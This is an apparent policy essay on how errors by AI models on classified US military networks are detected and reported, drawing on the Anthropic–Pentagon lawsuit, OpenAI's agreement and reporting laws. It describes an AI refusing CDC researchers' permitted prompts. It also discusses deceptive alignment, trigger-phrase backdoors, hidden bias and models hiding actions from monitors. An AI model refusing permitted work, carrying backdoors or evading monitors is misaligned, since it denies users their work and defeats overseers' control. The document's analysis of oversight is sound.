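The familiar examples give only modest support to the idea that finding faults takes many users. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected more than a handful of turns. Google's Gemini image generator was seemingly never tested on historical figures. Testing missed both faults, but a dozen curious people could have found them in an evening. GPT-4o's flattery wasn't rare either, and in that case the public clearly added a wider variety of requests, such as those for personal advice.

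Public use would also not reveal a fault that appears only with classified material, because the public would never type that material into a chatbot. Secrecy probably does the most harm when a government variant has a fault that the public version lacks and that would show up in ordinary conversation, because the public could have found it if given access.

Sullivan gives good reasons why classified users might not report what they notice. Service members do complain readily about GenAI.mil, although the work there is unclassified. Whether somebody else catches the faults that classified users miss is an empirical question.

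Trained users may well notice more errors than the public does. An analyst who has followed one country's navy for ten years will spot an invented ship that would fool almost anyone else, and she usually has other sources to check. But an expert with a firm view may accept an error that supports it.

Publicity can also help an enemy. Suppose a newspaper reported that a model used on drone footage mistakes trucks with a certain painted pattern for buses. Anyone who read the story could use that pattern to disguise trucks. Security researchers handle a similar problem by telling the manufacturer privately and publishing after the repair, so that others can learn from it. A fault found on a classified network may never be published. The danger from enemies is a good reason to delay disclosure, and it may justify permanent secrecy about a fault that nobody can repair, but it is a weak reason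 to conceal that a model invents footnotes in procurement memos.

Public feedback is also noisy. Users' thumbs-up clicks helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it contains the failures that journalists chose to cover. Developers can end up fixing a newsworthy fault before a more harmful one that gets less coverage.

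Public products also don't always give outsiders enough information to check a company's claims. In one of the May 2026 newsletter posts, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could verify the claim. Comparing classified use with an ideal of open scrutiny therefore exaggerates how much scrutiny secrecy removes.

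### Faults that users may never notice

A careful user can recognize ordinary errors, such as an invented ship or a swapped column. A system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user, because somebody specified its goals badly or training gave it goals that nobody intended. Some misalignment is obvious, as when a chatbot insults people. But a model might also behave well during testing and early use and differently later, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

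Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They treat deception as an engineering problem, though they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. In their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, published by Asterisk, they agreed that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect.

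Even a large number of users may not detect a subtle bias. A model might lean slightly toward one explanation whenever its sources conflict. Each summary would read well, and a user who sees one at a time would have nothing to compare it with. If each user's chance of exposing the bias is 1 in a billion, then a million users have a combined chance of about 0.1%. In practice, neither they nor a dozen analysts with clearances would be likely to expose it.

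A researcher would have a better chance of detecting hidden misalignment by running thousands of matched questions and counting which way the answers lean. Anyone with an account and some money can do this with a public model, but only the developer and the customer can do it with a government variant. For this problem, then, secrecy mainly excludes a small number of independent researchers, and an agency could replace some of them by hiring its own.

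Some defenses don't depend on anyone finding the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting a system's access to what it needs for its task, monitoring its actions and building in automatic cutoffs. An agency can do this on a classified network too, although outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had.

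## What the developer can see and change

Until 2026, outsiders could only guess whether a model's developer learned of its failures on classified networks. The best public evidence now comes from the filings in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon that year, in which both sides had to tell judges who could see what military users typed into Claude and who could change the model.

### The dispute

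In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in mass surveillance.

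On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3.

The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because the supplier might sabotage or tamper with them. Hegseth made two designations, each under a different statute. Anthropic challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

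### What Anthropic told the courts

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, first described the company's access in a March declaration. According to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), he stated that Anthropic could not remotely disable Claude or alter its behavior once it was running on Pentagon infrastructure, and that its staff could not log in to Pentagon systems. The California judge drew heavily on his second, more detailed declaration.

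According to the judge, Anthropic has no further role in a deployment after it supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. It can't view users' prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company therefore has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, and the two limits at the center of the dispute existed only in a contract.

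A deployed Claude model also doesn't change with use, and Anthropic can't push updates to it. To change it, the company has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon then test. The new model replaces the old one only if the Pentagon approves. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

This applies only to the model itself. A contractor's software usually surrounds the model and controls which documents and standing instructions it receives. The contractor can presumably change that software more easily, and doing so could cause a fault or remove one.

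Anthropic made the same case to the D.C. Circuit in a 96-page filing on April 22. Axios' *Anthropic* reports the company's claim that it has no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports the company's claim that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks.

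Anthropic had an obvious motive to say it couldn't reach the model, because a company without access can't sabotage a model during a battle. But the claim also reflected badly on Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful about how people use its models, because it was admitting that it couldn't check whether its most sensitive customer followed the rules.

Ramasamy also wrote in his second declaration that, outside the contract negotiations, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers, which implies that it received no complaints. Users in intelligence and defense agencies must have encountered some mistakes since 2024, but they may not have noticed them, may not have complained, or may have complained only to a help desk or a contractor. Complaints may also have reached Anthropic, and Ramasamy may have thought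 of them as routine requests. He was trying to show that the customers had been happy. Even so, his statement is about the closest thing in the public record to a count of the complaints from classified users that reached a developer.

The one known exception among Anthropic's government customers is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 it was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic found out and worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The refusals were easier to report than a plausible wrong answer would have been, because a user notices a refusal at once and can't continue her work.

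### What the Pentagon feared and what it conceded

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a declaration of March 17, he called such interference reasonably likely. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually told the California judge that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

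The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly train some unwanted behavior into its next model before handing it over. In principle, a company could train a model to give bad answers only when a certain phrase appears, and testers who never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong. But the government did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's technology had found any sign of tampering. It also did not dispute that the Pentagon decides when a new Claude model goes into use.

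The government argued inconsistently about its own tests. It relied on Ramasamy's description of them for one part of its case, and elsewhere warned that an update could introduce faults that are hard to detect. The warning is relevant to accidental faults too, because tests that can miss a planted flaw can also miss one that nobody intended. (An accidental flaw should usually be easier to find, since nobody designed it to get past the testers.)

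A fact is "undisputed" in court when the other side offers no real evidence against it. No judge inspected the servers to confirm this one. The government may have lacked evidence, been unwilling to reveal classified details, or believed it could win without disputing the point. Still, the Pentagon controls the systems, had months to examine them, and would have gained a great deal by showing that Anthropic could access them. Its failure to show this is better evidence that Anthropic lacked access than anything either side asserted.

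### Two rulings

The California judge, who ruled for Anthropic in August, found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the older statute is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

The D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon in September under the newer statute, which covers a risk from "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model afterwards. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate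 Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The two courts disagreed about the law, but neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to see or alter a model in use. Its lack of access is therefore one of the better-supported facts about any classified AI deployment.

Anthropic filed a request for a rehearing on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. The California injunction remains in force, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under the newer statute.

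Some of the evidence against Anthropic could discourage other developers from looking for faults. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The refusal appears to be the CDC problem, which Anthropic had already fixed.

The government also objected to a question an Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in a particular operation. Michael's memo listed the question among the things that had raised the company's risk level. The California judge noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's morality or legality, or about Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei,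 told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

A developer that can't see prompts has to ask people how they are using its model. A cautious company may ask fewer questions if they can later be taken as a sign of hostility, though there is no evidence yet that any company has done so.

### What OpenAI says about its agreement

OpenAI describes a closer relationship with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and expanded two days later. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", along with language on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It says it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards around the model.

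The deployment is "cloud-only", so the model runs in a data center and not on a drone or a laptop in the field. The cloud can still be closed, like those at Level 6. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards itself, including classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden. It says it can update them and use them to verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. Company engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system, and safety researchers with clearances will be "in the loop".

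If this is accurate, OpenAI has two feedback channels that Anthropic lacked or had only in a weaker form: its own monitoring, and employees who work alongside users and can hear complaints in person.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about Anthropic, since it comes from a company web page rather than sworn testimony that an opponent could challenge. OpenAI was defending a deal it had signed hours after the Pentagon broke with a competitor, and it wanted to persuade critics that it had given up less than they feared. The contract language quoted on the page covers only what the Pentagon may do with the system. It does not mention monitoring, prompts, classifiers or engineers, so a reader can't tell how far the Pentagon must allow any of them.

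Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which The Information later published. He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so his opinion isn't strong evidence. OpenAI wrote that other companies had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That criticism is better supported, because the court record suggests it was largely true of Claude Gov.

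Much less is clear about Google and xAI, since the Pentagon's May announcement gave almost no terms. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, so the two companies' agreements for classified networks probably contain one. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, but that doesn't establish whether Google or xAI accepted them, or whether either company can monitor its model on a classified network.

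### One wrong summary, two arrangements

Suppose a military intelligence officer gives the model a translated intercept that reads, "The trucks leave Thursday unless the bridge is still closed." The model's summary is "Trucks leave Thursday." She passes it on to her commander. On Thursday the trucks don't move, so she rereads the intercept and finds the condition the summary left out.

An analyst at the National Security Agency would be a more natural example, but OpenAI says its February agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement. The February agreement probably covers a headquarters. Anthropic's terms allowed customers to analyze foreign intelligence, so they permitted the same task with Claude. The Claude half of the example must be set before the Pentagon moved its work to other models.

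With Claude, the officer sees the error and Anthropic does not, as the court record establishes. The monitor would probably have given her prompt a low risk score because nothing about it looks like misuse, and Anthropic could not have read even a high score.

If the model were OpenAI's, the company's classifiers would presumably process the conversation. But OpenAI describes them as a way to enforce its limits on use, and summarizing a foreign intercept is permitted. A classifier that looks for surveillance of Americans isn't designed to flag a summary that omits a clause about a bridge. OpenAI probably wouldn't notice the error either, though this is an inference.

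**Who may be told.** The officer using Claude would probably contact the help desk of the contractor whose platform she was using. The contractor or the Pentagon could then tell Anthropic. The court record describes the company responding to Pentagon feedback on models under evaluation, but does not describe a procedure for complaints about a model already in use. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, so it presumably had employees who could lawfully hear the details if their work required it, though whether anyone had to tell them is a separate legal question.

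The route to OpenAI may be shorter, because the officer might know one of its engineers. The company has promised to supply engineers, but it hasn't said how many there are or where they work. If they are all at one office near Washington, an officer in Hawaii may never meet one. An engineer would also need permission to see this intercept.

The prompt almost certainly cannot leave the network under either arrangement, because the intercept is classified and only an official with the right authority could release it. This is an inference from the general rules on secrecy, as OpenAI has not said what happens to prompts or to conversations that its classifiers flag.

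As with the swapped columns, a harmless imitation, such as "The parcels arrive Monday unless the shop is shut," could leave the classified system. Engineers could then test hundreds of similar sentences and count how often the model drops the condition. They would need the same version of the model, which the developer presumably keeps.

The imitation might not reproduce the fault if, for example, the model made the mistake only because the translation was clumsy or because the officer had also pasted in 20 other messages. Someone would then have to investigate on the classified network. OpenAI says it has people who could do so. Anthropic would have depended more on the contractor and the Pentagon, because its own staff could not log in.

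The fastest repair is a standing instruction, which doesn't require a new model. Whoever maintains the platform could add one telling the model to preserve every condition in a message, much as OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the first night of the GPT-4o episode. No public source describes who may add one on a classified network, but doing so seems feasible under both arrangements.

If the instruction doesn't work, Anthropic has to train a replacement model. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test it with prompts that resemble real tasks, comparing its answers with earlier results and with human responses. This process is documented. The tests would reliably show whether the repair had worked only if somebody had told the testers about the dropped condition. When the failure is classified, whether anybody tells them depends on the earlier steps.

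The documents give less detail about OpenAI. The company says it updates its classifiers and that its researchers will "help improve systems over time". A better classifier would not improve the model's summaries, so fixing this fault would also require a new instruction or a new model. OpenAI hasn't said who tests or approves new models on the classified network. The Pentagon presumably does both, as it did with Claude. The two arrangements may therefore differ less in how they handle an unintended error like this than OpenAI's description suggests.

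Neither the court record nor OpenAI's account shows how long the old version stays in use. If officers asked for 500 summaries a day and the model made this mistake in one of every 1,000, each month the old version stayed in use would add about 15 wrong summaries.

The delay could easily last months. A company is unlikely to train a new model because of one missing clause, so the fix would probably have to wait for the next planned version and then for the Pentagon's tests. Returning to an older version might be faster if the contractor had kept one that didn't have the same fault and that the Pentagon had already approved. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o this way within days, but it controlled the servers and didn't need a customer's permission.

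Politics could have lengthened the delay in Anthropic's case. From March 2026 the Pentagon said it feared new versions of Claude, yet it kept using existing ones for months. If an officer had reported a fault during that time, the officials who had to approve the repair would have had a reason to refuse it. Whether this happened is not publicly known.

The approval step that protects the Pentagon from malicious updates also delays legitimate ones. A customer can shorten the wait by testing faster or by approving small changes with fewer checks, though fewer checks mean less protection.

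### What OpenAI's monitoring might involve

The biggest unknown in this comparison is what OpenAI's monitoring shows people at the company. OpenAI's description fits several arrangements. The classifiers might block forbidden requests automatically and send the company only totals. Employees with clearances might instead read the conversations that the classifiers flag, and perhaps a random sample of ordinary ones too.

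Only under the last arrangement does OpenAI have much chance of finding the missing bridge without a complaint. Even then, the reader would have to pick the right conversation from the sample and compare the summary with the original. A monitor may also record information its developer never receives, as happened with Claude Gov's risk scores. OpenAI's promise to "independently verify" its limits suggests that it receives more than Anthropic did, but it has not published any examples, procedures or figures.

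It is also unclear how OpenAI's control over its safeguards fits with the Pentagon's position in court. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and has "full control" over the safeguards it deploys. If it can tighten a classifier without permission, it can make the system refuse requests during an operation, which is close to what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted this because it trusted OpenAI more. Or the Pentagon may have to approve each update, in which case OpenAI has less control than "full control" suggests and may fix problems more slowly.

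The full contract would probably show who approves updates, and the May agreement may have changed the terms since February. Outsiders would need other evidence, such as testimony from OpenAI employees with clearances, to find out whether anyone at the company reads conversations. Anthropic's arrangements became public because the company sued its customer, but OpenAI has had no such dispute with the Pentagon.

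## What the law and company policies require to be reported

The officer who noticed the missing bridge could complain to a help desk, a contractor or an OpenAI engineer, or to no one. Law and contract determine whether anyone must pass her complaint on. The contracts for classified networks are mostly secret. No statute or public presidential order now in force clearly requires anyone to tell a developer about an ordinary wrong answer.

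### Presidential orders

The first broad American rules for AI in national security systems came in October 2024, in a framework accompanying the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. A national security system is, roughly, a government computer system that handles classified information or serves intelligence, weapons or military command. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It labeled others "high-impact" and required agencies to manage their risks and list them in an annual inventory. The inventory lists uses of AI rather than its errors, so it would not have included the missing bridge.

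President Trump replaced these rules on June 5, 2026. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, complained that the new memorandum contains little guidance for agencies on how to protect Americans' rights.

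NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems, had 90 days to write it, until September 3. There is no public sign of the policy, so they may be late or may have issued it without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date, which could contain reporting duties too.

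The public text of NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to cover accidental malfunctions and declining performance, but the term appears nowhere else in it. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head who makes an exception must notify two of the president's assistants in writing within 30 days, but no similar deadline applies to reporting a model's mistakes.

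The memorandum requires agencies to use AI that is "controllable", meaning that somebody can monitor and correct its results. Following this rule would help an agency catch a bad summary, but the agency would not have to tell the developer. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for how their people use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts this with accountability to outside regulators. Vinh Nguyen, one of its two contributors, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the memorandum's accountability mechanisms into law, which would make them harder for a later president to withdraw.

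### Public inventories and records requests

Civilian agencies follow a different document, the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which requires them to list their uses of AI every year and publish a version of the list. These rules don't apply to national security systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have also been exempt from listing individual uses publicly. The exemption therefore also covers unclassified platforms such as GenAI.mil.

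At the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian agency, the chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could do this without notifying Congress or the public.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but the agency may withhold those that are properly classified. Sometimes it may refuse even to confirm that a record exists. The act doesn't cover records that only the developer holds, so the public might not be able to obtain a complaint sent directly to the developer, even if it contained nothing secret.

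Records requests can work when the system is unclassified. The group Democracy Forward used them to obtain documents that, according to FedScoop, show Homeland Security had been working on a surveillance system with the contractor CACI since at least 2020. A reporter could also request complaints about GenAI.mil, but would first have to guess that they existed. The Pentagon might still withhold some on grounds other than classification, such as a supplier's commercial secrets.

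### Defense legislation

AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, as the most comprehensive of these annual acts so far on AI. Its Section 1513 calls for a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the framework will cover tampering, theft and incident reporting. The theft of a model would clearly count as an incident, but a careless summary written by a model probably wouldn't unless the Pentagon defines the term broadly.

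The act also creates a Pentagon committee on the future of AI. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes bill text that directs the committee to plan for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and the Institute for Law & AI lists an oversight strategy among its tasks. Because the committee's work concerns systems that don't exist yet, it is unlikely to receive complaints about current ones.

Section 1501 of the House's 2027 bill comes much closer to what the officer would need. As the House Armed Services Committee lists it, the section would create a department-wide "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program." MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* explains that the program would identify, track, analyze and fix problems in developing, testing, buying or operating AI. The missing bridge would plausibly count as a problem in operation. The proposal suggests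 that the Pentagon has no such program for all its AI today, though individual commands may well keep their own error logs.

The provision isn't law. The House passed the bill on July 22, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with the defense budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That budget is also in dispute.

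Another proposal, S. 4656, now before the U.S. Congress, is directed at suppliers. It defines a "covered contractor" as a company that supplies the Pentagon with a frontier model under contract, and defines a "covered incident". If a law like this required the company to report incidents, the company would still need a way to learn of them. Anthropic had no way of its own to learn of incidents on the Pentagon's networks.

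### Laws on developers

State and European laws instead require developers to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, argues that governments need to hear what happens after a model is in use, because even perfectly designed safety policies will miss some serious harms.

The governor signed SB 53 three months later, and it took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

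The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
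- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

SB 53 would not have required a report even if the commander had sent out a patrol because of the faulty summary and ten soldiers had died.

SB 53 has no general exemption for classified work, but lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under the law, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

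The law's wording about deception might cover a model on a classified network that evaded monitoring run by OpenAI, because the model would have deceived its developer. The same behavior might not be covered if only the Pentagon could see the monitoring. No court appears to have decided such a case.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it creates no duty to report incidents in December 2026. It follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the act lacks California's whistleblower protections and that neither state has an independent way to check what a developer reports. This is a particular weakness for classified use, because a state regulator can't check those reports by reading the news or trying the product.

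The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a company. The exclusion would cover the case of the missing bridge even if the headquarters were in Europe. But many government products share a model with civilian products, and that model isn't used exclusively for those purposes. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If a fault in such a model seriously harms civilian customers, the provider must report it even if an army uses the same model.

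American agencies published guidance on October 16, 2026 that fits classified use better, but it is voluntary. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. That definition would cover an agent that copied files it had no permission to touch, but not a model that left out half a sentence. The guidance defines near-misses separately. The agencies wrote it mainly for developers that train and test agents, though organizations that use agents can apply it too. They recommend notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

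### Could a company lawfully report a classified failure?

If an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance discovers a model on a classified network hiding some of its actions from the company's monitors, in a way that would count under SB 53, she can lawfully tell the Pentagon officials responsible for the system. She can also lawfully tell colleagues who have clearances and need the information for their work. These routes reach people who can repair the model.

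Reporting to California is harder. State officials generally have no right to receive classified information, even when state law sets a deadline for reporting it. If the engineer sent the logs anyway, she could face prosecution under the Espionage Act. The company could ask the Pentagon to approve an unclassified version, perhaps no more than "a deployed model concealed actions from a monitor". This might satisfy the state, but the Pentagon would decide whether the company could send it and how much it could include.

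The company can't declare its own summary unclassified, because information drawn from a classified record normally keeps that record's classification until an official with the right authority changes it. The standard security form for classified contracts also forbids contractors from publishing even unclassified information about the work without approval. The engineers who received the harmless sentence about parcels and a shop could therefore use it to repair the model, but might still need permission to write about it.

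Executive Order 13526 limits the government's discretion over what to classify. It forbids officials to classify information in order to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment, but allows them to classify the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. A model's tendency to misread troop movements would probably qualify, because an enemy could exploit it. A tendency to invent footnotes in procurement memos seems less likely to qualify. In practice, outsiders can rarely challenge the classification of a record they don't know exists.

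If the fault also appears in the public model, the company can disclose it more easily by reproducing the behavior on its own computers, without using anything from the classified case, and reporting or publishing what it finds. The public would then learn of the fault but not that a soldier had found it first. This option is not available if the fault exists only in a government variant.

### Reports that stay secret

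Companies or agencies may have reported problems privately even when there is no public report. The feedback exchange in Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon would have been private, and agreements with other companies may contain similar terms.

Congress receives secret reports as well. Under the National Security Act, intelligence agencies must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about any significant intelligence failure. If a model's error caused an agency to miss an attack, the agency would have to report the failure. But the law doesn't refer to AI, so the agency might report a mistaken assessment without mentioning that a model wrote the first draft.

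Cybersecurity has much more developed rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets requirements for national security systems that match or exceed those for other federal systems. The Pentagon's standard contract terms give suppliers 72 hours to report a cyber incident. A contractor would therefore normally have a deadline for reporting that a hacker stole the officer's intercept, but there is no publicly known deadline for reporting that its model misread the intercept.

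A user who thinks her superiors are ignoring a problem can report it outside her chain of command. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies may report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Other laws protect service members and employees of defense contractors who take certain complaints to an inspector general or to Congress.

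An urgent concern has to be a serious matter, such as a flagrant abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress. One dropped condition wouldn't meet this standard, but a hundred might if officials knew about them and kept using the model for targeting. These laws also permit people to report concerns but don't require them to. An analyst may reasonably fear that reporting would hurt her career, because retaliation is illegal but can be hard to prove.

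In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would add confidential and anonymous channels for people who report safety concerns about military AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The bill, which hasn't become law, would also require the Pentagon to keep records of how it selected targets, for review after an attack. These records could help investigators find model errors that nobody noticed at the time.

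### What companies publish about government variants

Anthropic publishes system cards for its main public models, but no card for Claude Gov is publicly known, and Anthropic did not mention one when it announced the model. The company may have given its test results to its customers, who have the most immediate need for them. Outsiders can read the card for the related public model, but that card doesn't cover how Claude Gov differs.

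California's SB 53 may eventually require more disclosure. It requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, even if they release it only to customers. Claude Gov came out in June 2025, before the law took effect, but a new government variant might count as substantially modified. The developer would then have to publish a report unless doing so conflicted with a federal contract, and it could redact whatever it needed to protect national security.

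Large developers also publish safety frameworks describing how they will test for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and what they will do if they find them. A framework may well apply to a government variant, because changing who can use a model doesn't remove its dangerous abilities. But the frameworks aren't designed to reveal everyday errors.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, covers only its mainline models for general use, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some models trained for specialized purposes don't fully fit. Claude Gov is probably one of them, though the constitution doesn't name it. If a leaked conversation showed Claude Gov doing something the public Claude would refuse, a reader couldn't tell from the constitution whether training had gone wrong or the customer had asked for it.

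The table shows how the main rules stood in December 2026. "Secret" here means only that the public does not normally see the reports.

| Rule | Status | Covers classified use? | Who receives the report | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 framework | Rescinded June 2026 | Yes | Officials inside the government | Mostly secret |
| Reporting policy under NSPM-11 | Ordered, no public text | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
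| AI use inventories under M-25-21 | In force | No | Budget office and the public | Public |
| Freedom of Information Act | In force | Agencies may withhold classified records | Whoever asks | Public if released |
| National Security Act | In force | Yes, for significant intelligence failures | Intelligence committees | Secret |
| 2026 defense act, Section 1513 | In force | Probably, for security incidents | Probably the Pentagon | Unknown |
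| House 2027 defense bill, Section 1501 | Not law | Probably | Probably the Pentagon | Unknown |
| Intelligence whistleblower law | In force, reporting is optional | Yes | Inspector general, then intelligence committees | Secret |
| California's SB 53 (incidents) | In force | Partly, with federal exceptions | Office of Emergency Services | Secret, with anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (incidents) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Unsettled | New York State | Probably secret |
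| EU AI Act (incidents) | In force for general-purpose models | No, if the use is exclusively military, defense or national security | EU AI Office | Mostly secret |
| October 2026 incident guidance | Voluntary | Possibly | Government agencies | Probably secret |
| Anthropic's system cards | Company practice | No card known for Claude Gov | Anyone | Public |

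## What has become known about models in use

There is no clear duty to report a model's ordinary mistakes publicly, so outsiders learn about models on classified networks mostly from unnamed people who talk to reporters. The main accounts from 2026 concern a raid, a war, a bombed school and a ship that American forces nearly boarded. Some describe only how AI was used, while the others describe real failures but don't show which language model, if any, was at fault.

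### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. About six weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima cited people familiar with the matter who said the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters wrote in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the raid itself, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did.

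None of these reports describes a mistake by Claude. The controversy was over whether Claude's use was allowed, because the mission included bombing and Anthropic's usage guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence. An Anthropic spokesperson would not discuss any operation but said the company worked closely with its partners to ensure they followed its policies. Since Anthropic could not see what military users typed, any assurance it had about the raid must have come from its partners or customers.

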